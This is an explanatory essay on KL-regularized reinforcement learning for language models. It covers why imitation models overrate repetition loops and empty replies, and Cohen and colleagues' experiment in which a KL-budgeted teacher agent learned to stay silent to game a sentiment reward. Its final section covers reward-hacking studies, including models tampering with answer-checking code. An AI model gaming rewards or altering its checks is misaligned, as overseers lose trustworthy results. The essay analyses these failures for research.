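An empty translation can be a model's most probable output and still have a low probability, because the model divides the rest among many acceptable translations. Suppose the empty translation has a probability of 0.1 percent and no good translation has more than 0.05 percent. The empty one ranks first, but sampling produces it only about once in a thousand tries. If human translators leave the page blank once in a million times, the model overrates the empty translation by a factor of 1,000, which is a reference error of 6.9 nats. We can tell it is overrated only by comparing the model with people, not from its rank. A policy that always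 returned nothing would have a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the model and 13.8 from the translators.

Language models that continue a text can have the same problem. Holtzman and colleagues found that, on a prompt about unicorns that speak English, beam search with a width of 64 or more made both GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL stop immediately. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) later applied exact search to models with 7 billion parameters, including two versions trained to follow instructions, to study the degenerate outputs that the models rate most likely. Searching models of that size required a new way to save memory.

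### Repeated words

In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a Transformer on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia and looked at its top-ranked prediction for each next word. The prediction repeated one of the previous 128 words 62 percent of the time, while the actual next word did so 49 percent of the time. The predictions also used about 11,600 different words, compared with 18,900 in the real text.

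When the model continued passages by greedy search, about 43 percent of the short word sequences it produced were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. In one continuation, a list of the languages in a song turned into the word "Portuguese" repeated over and over.

Welleck and colleagues conclude that the model gives too much probability to repetitive text. Their figures suggest this but don't establish it. A perfect model of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time ranks heads first at every toss, so all its top-ranked predictions are heads. Similarly, a perfect language model could rank a recent word first in 62 percent of cases when people use one in 49 percent. A direct test would add up all the probability the model gives to recent words and compare the total with 49 percent.

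Two models can have almost the same perplexity on human text but repeat themselves to very different degrees. Perplexity on human text measures the same thing as the imitation loss, so the loss hardly limits how much a model repeats itself when it writes on its own.

### Explanations for the loops

Researchers disagree about why models rate loops as so likely. Welleck and colleagues list several possible causes, including the Transformer design and the nature of human language, but consider the usual training objective a primary cause. That objective scores only the model's prediction of the next word after human text, so it never scores a passage the model has written itself. As evidence, they show that a different objective, which penalizes repeats, greatly reduces them.

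Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, looked for the cause of repetition in the training data. They sorted the passages in each of five datasets by how often pairs of adjacent words recurred, divided each dataset into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Within each dataset, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. The models also amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

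The researchers tested whether repetition in the training data was a cause of repetition in the model's output. While training on Wikipedia text, they hid a random 60 percent of the repeated phrases from the model's attention, the mechanism by which it uses earlier words to predict the next one. This lowered the share of repeated four-word sequences in its output from 32.6 percent to 2.1 percent. Hiding the same number of random words lowered it only to 22.7 percent. The share in human text was 0.3 percent.

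The treatment raised perplexity on real text from 22.0 to 28.3, so the model became worse at predicting human writing while its own writing became more human in this respect. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs to find out why repetition is so useful to a model. About half were grammatical, and the rest were mostly fixed expressions or words related to the article's subject. Hiding the earlier occurrence made a clear difference only for the subject-related words. An article about whales is likely to mention whales again, and a model that learns to copy from earlier text predicts this well.

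These explanations are compatible. The model learns to copy from its training data because copying often predicts the next word, and the objective does little to discourage endless copying because looping passages are rare in human text. Li and colleagues argue that the objective is only a superficial explanation, since their model used the same objective and repeated itself much less. But both groups measured repetition mainly under greedy search, so their results mostly explain why loops rank first, not how much more probability the model gives them than people would.

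Once a loop has started, each repetition also makes the next one more likely, which later experiments measured in detail.

### Size, later training and current models

Holtzman and colleagues expected that larger models trained in the same way would not solve the problem. Li and colleagues tested this on OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters. Repetition under greedy search fell sharply as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters but little beyond that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal.

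Further training on examples of instructions and good answers had a larger effect, as long as the examples were not repetitive. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 repeated 47.8 percent of its word pairs. After training on Alpaca, a set of instructions with mostly short answers, it repeated 15.1 percent. The researchers also built a set of instructions from Wikipedia text that was about twice as repetitive as Alpaca, and the model trained on that set repeated 54.1 percent. The reference policy in a KL penalty is often a model that has had this kind of training, in which case its faults depend partly on which examples the developers chose.

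By 2025, leading chat models mostly avoided loops even under greedy decoding, according to *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025). Open reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are an exception. DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen's QwQ generally need a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid loops. The paper adds that even leading models sometimes loop in products such as the code editor Cursor.

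The most recent broad measurement is in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), which tests a method for suppressing loops. Before applying the method, the researchers recorded how often six models continued an exact sequence from earlier in the text. A token counts if it and the four tokens before it repeat an earlier sequence. The table shows the results for plain sampling at temperature 1.

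| Model | Parameters | Tokens that continue an earlier sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 13.0% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 8.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 7.6% |

The rate falls with size from 3 billion parameters upward, but the smallest model has the lowest rate of all, so Weidmann and colleagues' description of the rate as falling with size doesn't fit the full range. Among the three Qwen 2.5 models, the rate rises from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and then falls slightly. The researchers ran the two largest models in a compressed form that they say tends to increase repetition, so these models' normal rates may be lower than those in the table.

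These figures come from plain sampling, which follows B's actual probabilities, so they are more relevant to the KL penalty than results from greedy search. When the researchers also restricted sampling in the two smallest models to the more probable tokens, the average rate rose from 10.6 to 13.6 percent, as expected if loops are among the more probable continuations.

But the researchers did not ask people to answer the same prompts, so the figures do not measure reference errors. More than half of their 240 prompts encourage looping, for example with long conversations or loops already planted in the text. Another 40 call for repetition that a person would also produce, such as copying a passage exactly. A rate of 7.6 percent could therefore be far above the human rate on some prompts and close to it on others. Weidmann and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to closed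 commercial models, whose probabilities outsiders usually cannot inspect in full.

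## Why does a repeated phrase cost so little once it has started?

The KL penalty on a token depends on how much more probable the policy makes it than the imitation model B does, given the text so far. At the start of a loop, a repeat is improbable under B, so forcing one adds a large penalty. But each repetition raises the probability that B assigns to the next one, often to nearly 1, and forcing a token that B would almost certainly have produced anyway adds almost nothing. Once a policy has entered a loop, it can therefore stay there for hundreds of tokens with little further penalty.

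### How each repetition makes the next more likely

Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tested, the probability GPT-2 assigned to a phrase rose with each repetition. This held for short and long phrases, including phrases sampled at random instead of taken from human text.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in more detail in *Learning to Break the Loop* and named it self-reinforcement. They trained a Transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia text and gave it sentences repeated 100 times in a row. They then compared the probability of the same word in different copies, such as the first and second "oranges" in "I love oranges. I love oranges." They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random words.

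After one copy, more than 90 percent of the words in each of the three sets were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability rose with further copies until it reached a ceiling. It rose faster for real sentences than for random words, and among the Wikipedia sentences it rose highest for those that were most probable to begin with. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why greedy search falls into loops. It writes probable sentences, which are the most likely to be repeated. An optimizer that gains from looping can likewise pick a sentence that incurs little penalty when repeated.

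Newer models behave the same way. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, fed English and Chinese sentences, repeated up to 200 times, to eleven open instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. From the first repetition onward, the median token had a probability above 0.95. But it took 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model, before every token had a probability of at least 0.9 in half of the sentences. After 200 repetitions, the typical odds in favor of the next repeated token were about 400 to 1 in Llama 3.2 3B and 66 million to 1 in Gemma 2 9B.

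Speech models show a similar effect. *Full-duplex* models, which listen and talk at the same time, can start repeating a word in long conversations. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the model's recent output. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model said it over the next 20 seconds.

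### Why a good predictor would also continue a loop

Chen and Wang note that researchers usually attribute the rise in probability to induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Experiments by Li and colleagues on repeated phrases suggested that copying helps a model predict ordinary writing. But even a predictor with no special tendency to copy would learn to continue loops if its training data contained a few of them.

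Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, showed this in an artificial task. They trained small Transformers on random walks through a network of points. At most points, the walk moved toward its goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3, a little like a person who sometimes starts a problem over. In one version, they replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that went back and forth between the start and the first junction. As a loop went on, the probability that the model trained on this data would return to the start rose toward 1. Without the looping examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

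A few looping examples are enough because ordinary walks rarely repeat the same round trip many times. An ordinary walk goes from the start to the junction and back with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so it begins with five such round trips about 0.04 percent of the time. The looping walks always begin this way, and they make up 0.1 percent of the data. After five round trips, a walk is therefore more than twice as likely to be looping as ordinary, and an ideal predictor would give about an 80 percent chance of another return. After ten, the chance would be nearly 100 percent.

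If a person has written the same line 20 times on a page, it is probably a joke, a song, a computer log or a copying mistake, and the 21st line will quite likely be the same. So B's near-certainty deep inside a loop may be about right, and much of the reference error probably comes from the first few repeats. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.02 percent of the sentences in their Wikipedia text repeated the sentence before. If people repeat sentences at that rate, forcing the first repeat adds 8.5 nats of divergence from people, but less from any B that makes the repeat more likely than people do.

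Another result suggests that Xu and colleagues' model exaggerated the probability of repeats. They trained it on sentences repeated many times, with a loss that taught it to halve a word's probability at each new copy, and mixed this with ordinary training. Afterward, the probability of a repeat dropped quickly as copies accumulated. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also improved slightly, from 25.7 to 24.3, so self-reinforcement was not necessary for predicting that text well. The improvement may partly come from the extra ordinary training, and Wikipedia has fewer jokes and song lyrics, which often repeat phrases, than the wider web.

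### What a loop costs in nats

In this example, which uses made-up probabilities, a policy samples a ten-token sentence from B and then repeats it 24 times, for 250 tokens in all. Each token has a probability under B of 0.5 in the second copy, 0.9 in the third and 0.99 from then on. Forcing a token of probability p adds −ln p nats to the policy's KL divergence from B.

| Part of the text | Probability of each token under B | KL added, in nats | Total so far | Average per token so far |
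|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | sampled from B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second copy | 0.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.35 |
| Third copy | 0.9 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 0.27 |
| Copies 4 to 25 | 0.99 | 2.2 | 10.2 | 0.04 |

The total penalty for the loop is about 10 nats, and the second copy accounts for two thirds of that. Extending the loop to 100 copies, or 1,000 tokens, would raise the total to only 17.7 nats.

Holtzman and colleagues measured human text at about 2.5 nats per token under GPT-2 Large. At that rate, a policy that always writes the same 250 tokens of ordinary prose would be 625 nats from B. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the made-up numbers, since the loop's 24 repeats would add only 48 nats even at 2 nats each.

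Measurements by Chen and Wang can replace some of these numbers. They prove that the probability of a loop lasting another m copies is the product of the probabilities of completing each copy. Under plain sampling, the KL that a policy needs to force those m copies is minus the logarithm of that product. After 200 repetitions, the median chance of leaving the loop during the next copy ranged from about 10 percent in Llama 3.2 3B to 0.016 percent in Qwen3 8B. At those rates, forcing another 100 copies would take about 10.5 nats in the first model and 0.016 in the second. The 0.1 nats per copy in the example is therefore close to the highest of the eleven measured values, although early copies probably require more KL than copies after the 200th.

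These figures leave out the KL divergence from entering the loop. Another of Chen and Wang's experiments gives a rough estimate of the total for entering the loop and staying in it. They asked models for structured text, such as lists, tables and data files, and let them write up to 3,000 tokens. With plain sampling at temperature 1, Qwen3 4B looped until it reached the limit in 24 of 360 attempts, while Llama 3.1 8B never did. A policy that looped to the limit on every one of these prompts would therefore have an average KL divergence from Qwen3 4B of at least 2.7 nats, or about 0.0009 nats per token. The true average is higher if some prompts produce loops much more often than others.

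Forcing a loop of any kind takes less KL divergence than the example suggests, because the policy doesn't have to repeat one particular sentence at one particular point. Suppose B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling into a long loop after each of 20 sentences. Forcing a loop after the first sentence takes 6.9 nats, but forcing one somewhere in the text takes only 3.9, because the policy can start it at random after any of the 20 sentences.

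### Why the average per token hides the loop

The loop's 10 nats look harmless as an average of 0.04 per token. A policy that spread them evenly over 250 tokens of ordinary text could change the probabilities only slightly at each step. For example, where B was evenly split between two words, the policy could shift the odds only to about 64 to 36.

In the loop, by contrast, 6.9 of the 10.2 nats fall on tokens 11 to 20, so the reported average shrinks as the loop gets longer. A developer who plots the KL of each token would see a spike at the start of the second copy, where the text turned into a loop, and then almost nothing. The low values after the spike can make the rest of the loop look like text that B would have written on its own.

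The KL penalty for a loop would be even smaller under top-p sampling, the most common way of generating text. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, and drops the rest. If a single token already has a probability of 0.9, it becomes the only candidate. In Chen and Wang's test, 71 to 100 percent of the repeated passages, depending on the model, ended up with only one candidate at every token. Truncating B in this way before computing the KL would rule out many of the rare, unsuitable tokens that plain sampling allows, but it would also reduce the penalty for continuing such a loop to exactly zero.

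### Low KL is different from high probability

It is tempting to think of the KL penalty as a preference for probable text. If so, it would push the policy toward loops by itself, since loops are among the most probable texts. It doesn't, because of a second term. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL gives

−KL(π||B) = (average of ln B(y) under π) + (entropy of π)

The entropy, the average of −ln π(y), measures how varied the policy's outputs are. It is zero for a policy that always writes the same thing. The penalty therefore favors both variety and outputs that are probable under B. The table compares four policies that each write 250 tokens, assuming that text sampled from B has an average surprisal of 2.5 nats per token under B.

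| Policy | Average of ln B | Entropy | KL from B, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from B | −625 | 625 | 0 |
| Always writes the same ordinary text | −625 | 0 | 625 |
| Samples a sentence, then repeats it 24 times | −35 | 25 | 10 |
| Always writes the same sentence 25 times | −35 | 0 | 35 |

Any single loop in the table has a log-probability about 590 nats higher than that of any single ordinary text, but the policy with the lowest KL is B itself. Without a reward, the penalty keeps the policy at B, so the policy produces loops only as often as B does.

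The table also shows that the penalty is zero when ordinary text varies as it does under B, and large when the agent controls exactly what the text says. A loop has almost no content left to control after the first few copies, so further copies add little to the penalty. Silence is an even simpler case, because an empty reply contains a single decision, and the agent that learned to say nothing in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues was penalized for only a few such decisions.

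Useful behavior usually lies between these extremes. If B writes a working program once in a million tries, a policy that always writes one is 13.8 nats from B, which is farther than the loop in the example. If both get the same proxy reward, the loop scores higher after the penalty.

### What happens when probability itself is the reward

Some researchers have tried rewarding a model for writing text that it finds probable or for being confident. The entropy term explains why this is risky. Suppose the reward is ln B(y), the log probability under the fixed imitation model. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

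π*(y) = B(y)^(1 + 1/β) / Z

The exponent exaggerates every difference in probability. A coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time under B would land heads 98.9 percent of the time at β = 0.1. A run of 100 heads has a probability of 6.5 × 10⁻²³ under B, but would occur about a third of the time at β = 0.1.

The result is more extreme if the reward comes from the changing policy instead of from B. With a reward of ln π(y), the objective becomes

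J(π) = β · (average of ln B(y) under π) − (1 − β) · (entropy of π)

For any β between 0 and 1, the objective now penalizes variety. Its optimum is a policy that always produces the most probable output under B. The coin would land heads every time, and a translation system whose top-scoring translation is empty would always return an empty translation. Real training may not reach this optimum.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, ran experiments of the second kind while developing a way to train models on mathematics problems without giving them the answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The current policy computed its own reward, and the training objective included a small KL penalty for moving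 away from the starting model. They compared several rewards.

The first was negative entropy, which is high when the model is nearly certain of each next token. The 1.5-billion-parameter model already wrote many repetitive answers before this training. After a few updates, it produced the same character over and over, whatever the question. Self-reinforcement makes this unsurprising, since a long run of identical tokens makes the next one very predictable.

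The second reward was the log probability of the whole answer. With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy dropped sharply. Short answers have an advantage under this reward whether or not they are correct, just as short translations did in beam search.

The obvious fix is to divide by the length, giving the average log probability per token. Zhao and colleagues tried this on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and found the opposite problem. The model got a higher reward by writing longer answers, and training became unstable. They don't describe the text of those answers, but the loop in the earlier example shows how a longer answer can score higher. Its average rises from −2.5 nats per token after one copy to −0.14 after 25 copies and −0.04 after 100.

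Zhao and colleagues recommend a method called Intuitor, which uses a reward they call self-certainty. This is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over all tokens to the model's prediction, averaged over the answer. It is high when the model gives very little probability to most of the vocabulary. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 54.4 to 61.2 percent for the larger model, compared with 63.6 percent when training used the correct answers. Accuracy still reached 59.8 percent without the KL penalty, so the penalty was not what prevented a collapse. It mattered more for skills that the training didn't cover. On a coding test, the model scored 8.1 percent without a penalty and 15.3 percent with β set to 0.005.

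When Zhao and colleagues computed the self-certainty reward with the unchanged starting model, the policy learned to exploit it after about 100 updates. It answered the question and then added a second problem that it had already solved, which raised its average certainty. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the changing policy computed the reward instead. The formulas above suggest the reverse for plain log probability, so the danger depends on the reward as well as on which model computes it.

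Some of the collapses in these experiments may reflect unstable training rather than the reward itself, because the larger model's performance also fell severely when Zhao and colleagues trained it on random rewards, zero or one with equal chance. The direction of each failure is more informative, since rewarding the raw log probability shortened answers and rewarding the average lengthened them, as the arithmetic predicts.

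Rewarding confidence can improve a model's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues cite two other papers from 2025, by Agarwal and colleagues and by Prabhudesai and colleagues, in which rewarding low entropy did this without any correct answers to learn from. Zhao and colleagues' own results help to reconcile this with the collapse. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter model with the entropy reward, its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with self-certainty, then declined steadily over two passes through the data as its answers grew longer. A model that already solves many problems can improve by becoming more consistent, because its most probable answers are often right. If a model starts out prone to repetition, as the smaller one did, the same reward strengthens the repetition first.

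## What happened when a language model was trained under a strict KL limit?

The arithmetic in the previous section suggests that an optimizer could keep a text in a loop with very little KL. Cohen and colleagues tested whether an optimizer would find such a pattern under a KL limit it could not exceed. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward depended on how happy the student sounded. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student also said nothing.

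### The conversation and its reward

The experiment used the base version of Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text, both as the teacher's reference policy and to write the student's side of the conversation. Each episode was a transcript of 256 tokens with a fixed opening, and a label at the start of a line showed who was speaking. The agent wrote the teacher's turns, choosing each token until it had written the student's label. Mixtral then continued as the student until it wrote the teacher's label again. DistilBERT, a small sentiment model, then scored the student's reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the agent received the score as its reward.

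The researchers wanted a reward that plausibly goes along with good outcomes in ordinary conversations but that nobody would truly want to maximize.

An empty reply has neutral sentiment, so it scored 0.5. The agent received a score for every reply, and late scores counted as much as early ones, so it could also gain by fitting more replies into the 256 tokens. The table uses made-up lengths to show how much this could matter. An exchange is one turn by the teacher and one by the student.

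| Conversation | Tokens per exchange | Student replies | Reward per reply | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32 | 8 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Every reply perfectly happy | 32 | 8 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Silent, with blank lines between turns | 10 | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Silent, without blank lines | 8 | 32 | 0.5 | 16.0 |

With these lengths, silence earns up to twice as much as a conversation in which the student is delighted every time.

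### Replacing the penalty with a budget

Cohen and colleagues switched to a KL budget because they could not find a constant penalty that restrained the agent and still let it learn. In the table, silence without blank lines earns 11.2 more reward than ordinary conversation. Suppose it takes 20 nats. The penalty per nat, β, must then be above 0.56 to outweigh the gain. But the agent learns in small steps, and if a slightly warmer tone gains 0.3 in reward for 1 nat, that penalty exceeds the gain and the agent stays with Mixtral's behavior. With a much lower β, the agent can learn, but it may eventually learn to be silent.

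They enforced the budget with a single layer added on top of Mixtral, which itself did not change during training. The layer took Mixtral's internal activations and the fraction of the episode remaining as input, and adjusted the score of each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. It also produced a number that set how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token.

The program then blended the adjusted prediction with Mixtral's own, in whatever proportion gave that amount of KL. Suppose the agent is steering toward a token to which Mixtral gives a probability of 1 percent. Raising that to 100 percent would take 4.6 nats. If the agent sets aside only 2 nats, the blend gives the token a probability of about 58 percent. After each token, the program subtracted from the budget the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the agent to its probability under Mixtral.

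Training lasted 6 million steps, and the budget rose gradually from zero to its final value over the first half. The researchers trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable if the aim is to see what a competent optimizer does, but it leaves only three agents for each budget. The number is small partly because the seven runs took about 25 days on two graphics processors.

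### An early switch to silence

The 20-nat agent used much of its KL budget to make its first few replies empty, after which further empty replies needed almost no KL. It also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, which let it fit in more replies and likewise needed little KL after the first time. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small to change the spacing or ensure that its replies were empty. It still used almost all of that budget to make empty replies more likely, with moderate success.

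The agent's design probably encouraged it to use its KL budget early. Before training, the added layer set aside one sixteenth of the remaining budget for each token. An agent that kept to this fraction would use 64 percent of its budget on its first 16 tokens and 87 percent on its first 32. Training could change the fraction, but switching to silence early also earns the most reward, because it improves every later exchange. The timing is therefore weak evidence about Mixtral. The continued silence is stronger evidence. With most of its budget gone, the agent could no longer force anything improbable, so Mixtral itself must have given a high probability to more silence.

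The researchers then doubled the episodes to 512 tokens, kept the total KL budgets the same and trained the agents for another 3 million steps. The 10-nat agent's replies were empty about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent's were empty more often, even though halving the KL available per token might be expected to make both agents behave more like Mixtral.

An agent with 10 nats of KL over 256 tokens and one with 20 nats over 512 tokens have the same average KL per token, 0.039 nats, but the 20-nat agent was silent more often. This makes sense if the agent switches to silence once and then stays silent. If the switch is complete by token 60, silence fills 77 percent of a 256-token transcript and 88 percent of a 512-token one.

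### How a language model judged the transcripts

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI chat model, to compare pairs of transcripts. For each pair, it chose which transcript was better and which was more complex or unpredictable.

| Comparison | Preferred as better | Preferred as more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
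| The 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Allowing more KL made the teacher worse and simpler. The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points, as expected with about 300 pairs per comparison. But they mainly reflect chance differences between conversations. Agents from separate training runs can also differ, and three agents per budget are too few to estimate by how much.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but even a weak judge can tell a conversation from a column of empty lines, so a better one would probably give the same verdicts. The comparisons measure only quality, though, and a bad transcript isn't necessarily one that Mixtral overrates.

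### Does Mixtral overrate silence?

Cohen and colleagues point out that, under a KL limit of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that Mixtral does about once in 22,000 conversations. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would show a teacher repeatedly saying nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the process that produced Mixtral's training data, though at most 10 nats from Mixtral. If so, the average reference error on the agent's outputs is positive.

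This is a judgment of plausibility, since nobody counted silent teachers in a body of human text. The figure of one in 22,000 also applies only to an agent that falls silent every time, and the 10-nat agent did not. Suppose an agent falls silent in a share q of its conversations and people do so in a share h. Its KL divergence from people is then at least

q · ln( q/h ) + (1−q) · ln( (1−q)/(1−h) )

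The table shows how rare silence must be among people for this minimum to exceed 10 nats.

| Share of the agent's conversations that turn silent | Human rate needed for more than 10 nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | below 1 in 22,000 |
| 90% | below 1 in 96,000 |
| 75% | below 1 in 1.3 million |
| 50% | below 1 in 1.9 billion |

People may be able to judge fairly well by intuition whether something happens once in 22,000 conversations, but not whether it happens once in 1.9 billion. A looser definition of silence, such as three empty replies in a row, would cover more of the agent's conversations, but also more human ones.

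The 20-nat agent was silent much more reliably, so the first row of the table is closer to its behavior, but its KL budget was twice as large. The same argument would show that it is more than 20 nats from people only if human teachers fall silent like this in fewer than one conversation in 485 million. The true threshold may be less extreme, because the agent used part of its budget on the spacing.

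Some human documents contain rows of speaker labels with nothing after them. A worksheet may ask pupils to fill in a dialogue, and a web page may lose its text when software copies it. If such pages account for much of the probability that Mixtral gives to silence, its estimate may be roughly right for web pages but wrong for teachers. That would still be a problem for a designer who wanted the agent to behave like a teacher.

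On the other hand, people normally write a speaker's label to introduce speech, and few worksheets go blank halfway through a conversation about a student's worries. It seems more likely than not that Mixtral overestimates the probability of this kind of silence, but the experiment doesn't show by how much, because it measured how far the agent was from Mixtral and not how far either was from human writing.

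### Other causes of the silence

The reward favored silence. If a neutral reply had earned 0 instead of 0.5, silence would have earned nothing. If the reward had been the average score per reply instead of the total, silence would have earned 0.5, less than the 0.6 assumed above for ordinary conversation. Either change would probably have removed the agent's incentive to say nothing. But neither would have changed the amount of KL that silence takes. Under Mixtral's predictions, that amount was small enough for 20 nats to cover.

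The KL limit applied only to the teacher's tokens, so the simulated student's silence used none of the agent's budget. The student also wrote at a temperature of 0.05, at which a model almost always picks its most probable token. If Mixtral gave an empty reply a probability of 90 percent, a student at temperature 1 would speak in about one reply in ten, and the chance of 25 empty replies in a row would be about 7 percent. At 0.05, the student would practically never speak. A student that spoke more often would probably have made silence harder to maintain, because each interruption could break the pattern and force the agent to use more KL to restore it.

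A real student would also be likely to ask what was wrong, or to leave. In this experiment, Mixtral's errors could therefore help the agent both by making the teacher's silence seem normal and by producing a student who went along with it. Only the first error is a fault in the KL limit. The second would remain even if the limit used the true behavior of human teachers, though the agent could then exploit it only by behaving in ways that human teachers sometimes do.

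The training method may also have favored simple behavior. The agent's added layer could adjust Mixtral's token scores only through a weighted sum of Mixtral's activations. Such a layer could easily raise the score of a line break after the teacher's label, but it could not easily produce a clever and manipulative conversation. A more flexible optimizer might have found a more complex way to earn reward.

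### The theory and how much of it the experiment supports

Cohen and colleagues have a theoretical explanation for this kind of failure. In a new situation, an ideal predictor gives some probability to simple rules that the person might start to follow, such as maximizing a particular reward. An agent can therefore start earning nearly the maximum reward, and its KL from the predictor will depend mainly on how short a computer program can be and still describe the reward and the new situation.

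Their proof concerns an idealized predictor, impossible to build, that considers every possible computer program. They regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that its failure should make people wary as real predictors become more careful and open-minded.

They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole explanation. In the theory, the agent's behavior is simple because a short program can describe it as whatever earns the most reward. Silence is simple in a more ordinary sense, since the agent writes nothing. They think silence is probably also the best strategy for this reward, but that is uncertain. If the agent could get the student to answer each empty turn with a single happy word, each reply would presumably score close to 1 while adding only a token or two.

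They consider the rest of the argument demonstrated, in particular that an agent can redirect an imitation model toward a simple behavior that the people it imitates would not show. There is good evidence that the agent can redirect the model, but the claim that those people would not behave this way depends on the judgment about one conversation in 22,000. The experiment also didn't vary how unusual the situation was, although novelty is central to the theory. Conversations between a teacher and a student are a familiar kind of text, and this one may have become unfamiliar only after the agent's first empty replies.

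They write in the abstract that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely, and they call their evidence a sign that the formal results are plausibly relevant in practice. That is a fair description of an experiment with six usable agents, one reward and one reference model. The abstract is identical in the 2024 preprint and the version published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

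They also suggest that the result helps explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, but this is still a hypothesis. The gold reward can also fall because an optimizer exploits mistakes in the proxy with text that people could well have written, so we can't tell from the fall alone whether reward errors or reference errors caused it.

The abstract also describes all leading language models as kept near a purely predictive base model by KL regularization. That is too broad, since the reference model is often not purely predictive and some developers use no penalty. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that training on problems with checkable answers also uses regularization, but with different best practices. The choice of reference could change the result of this experiment. A model trained on example answers has probably seen very few empty ones, so it may give silence less probability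 than Mixtral's base version did, and 20 nats might no longer be enough to let the trained model stay silent.

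## Can an optimizer find strings that the imitation model wrongly accepts?

An optimizer can exploit an output that the imitation model B overrates only if its search finds that output, so the danger from an error in B depends partly on how good the search is. Ordinary sampling from B produces such an output with the probability that B assigns it. Training for reward can search more effectively, because it makes any high-scoring output more common and then searches from there. Cohen and colleagues note that simple behaviors such as a silent teacher are fairly unlikely to appear in direct samples from an imitator, but that a reward-trained agent can benefit from seeking them out.

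### What sampling can reach

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts with a policy identical to the imitation model. A response that never appears in the policy's samples gets no score, so training can't favor it.

The table shows how often an output would appear in 76,800 samples from B. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained models in runs of this size against a judge, a second language model that decides whether each answer is right.

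| Probability of the output under B | KL needed to produce it every time, in nats | Expected appearances in 76,800 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 77 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 0.08 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 0.00008 |

A KL budget of 21 nats would let a policy produce the one-in-a-billion output every time, but the policy would almost certainly never find it in a run of this size.

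Even an output that does appear may be too rare to learn from. In one run against a judge with a known weakness, the kind of response that exploited it appeared only 5 times in 76,800 samples, and the policy never adopted it, even though training used no KL penalty. At that rate, about 1 in 15,000, producing the exploit every time would require a KL divergence of only 9.6 nats. Five examples over 300 updates were probably too few to change the policy.

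An exploit's rarity at the start of training doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking, though. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when reward hacking will begin, finds that the initial rate of hacking doesn't determine this. A policy that rarely hacks at first may discover the exploit and amplify it quickly, and changing the learning rate or the number of samples can shift the onset substantially. Earlier training can also make an exploit easier to find. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), where models could tamper with the code that checked their answers, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. A 7-billion-parameter model did so only after fine-tuning had introduced the trick, and then cheated about 96 percent of the time.

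*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a general estimate of the difficulty. Estimating averages under one distribution with samples from another requires roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL is the KL divergence between the two. That is about 22,000 samples at 10 nats and 485 million at 20. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies the same threshold to rare events.

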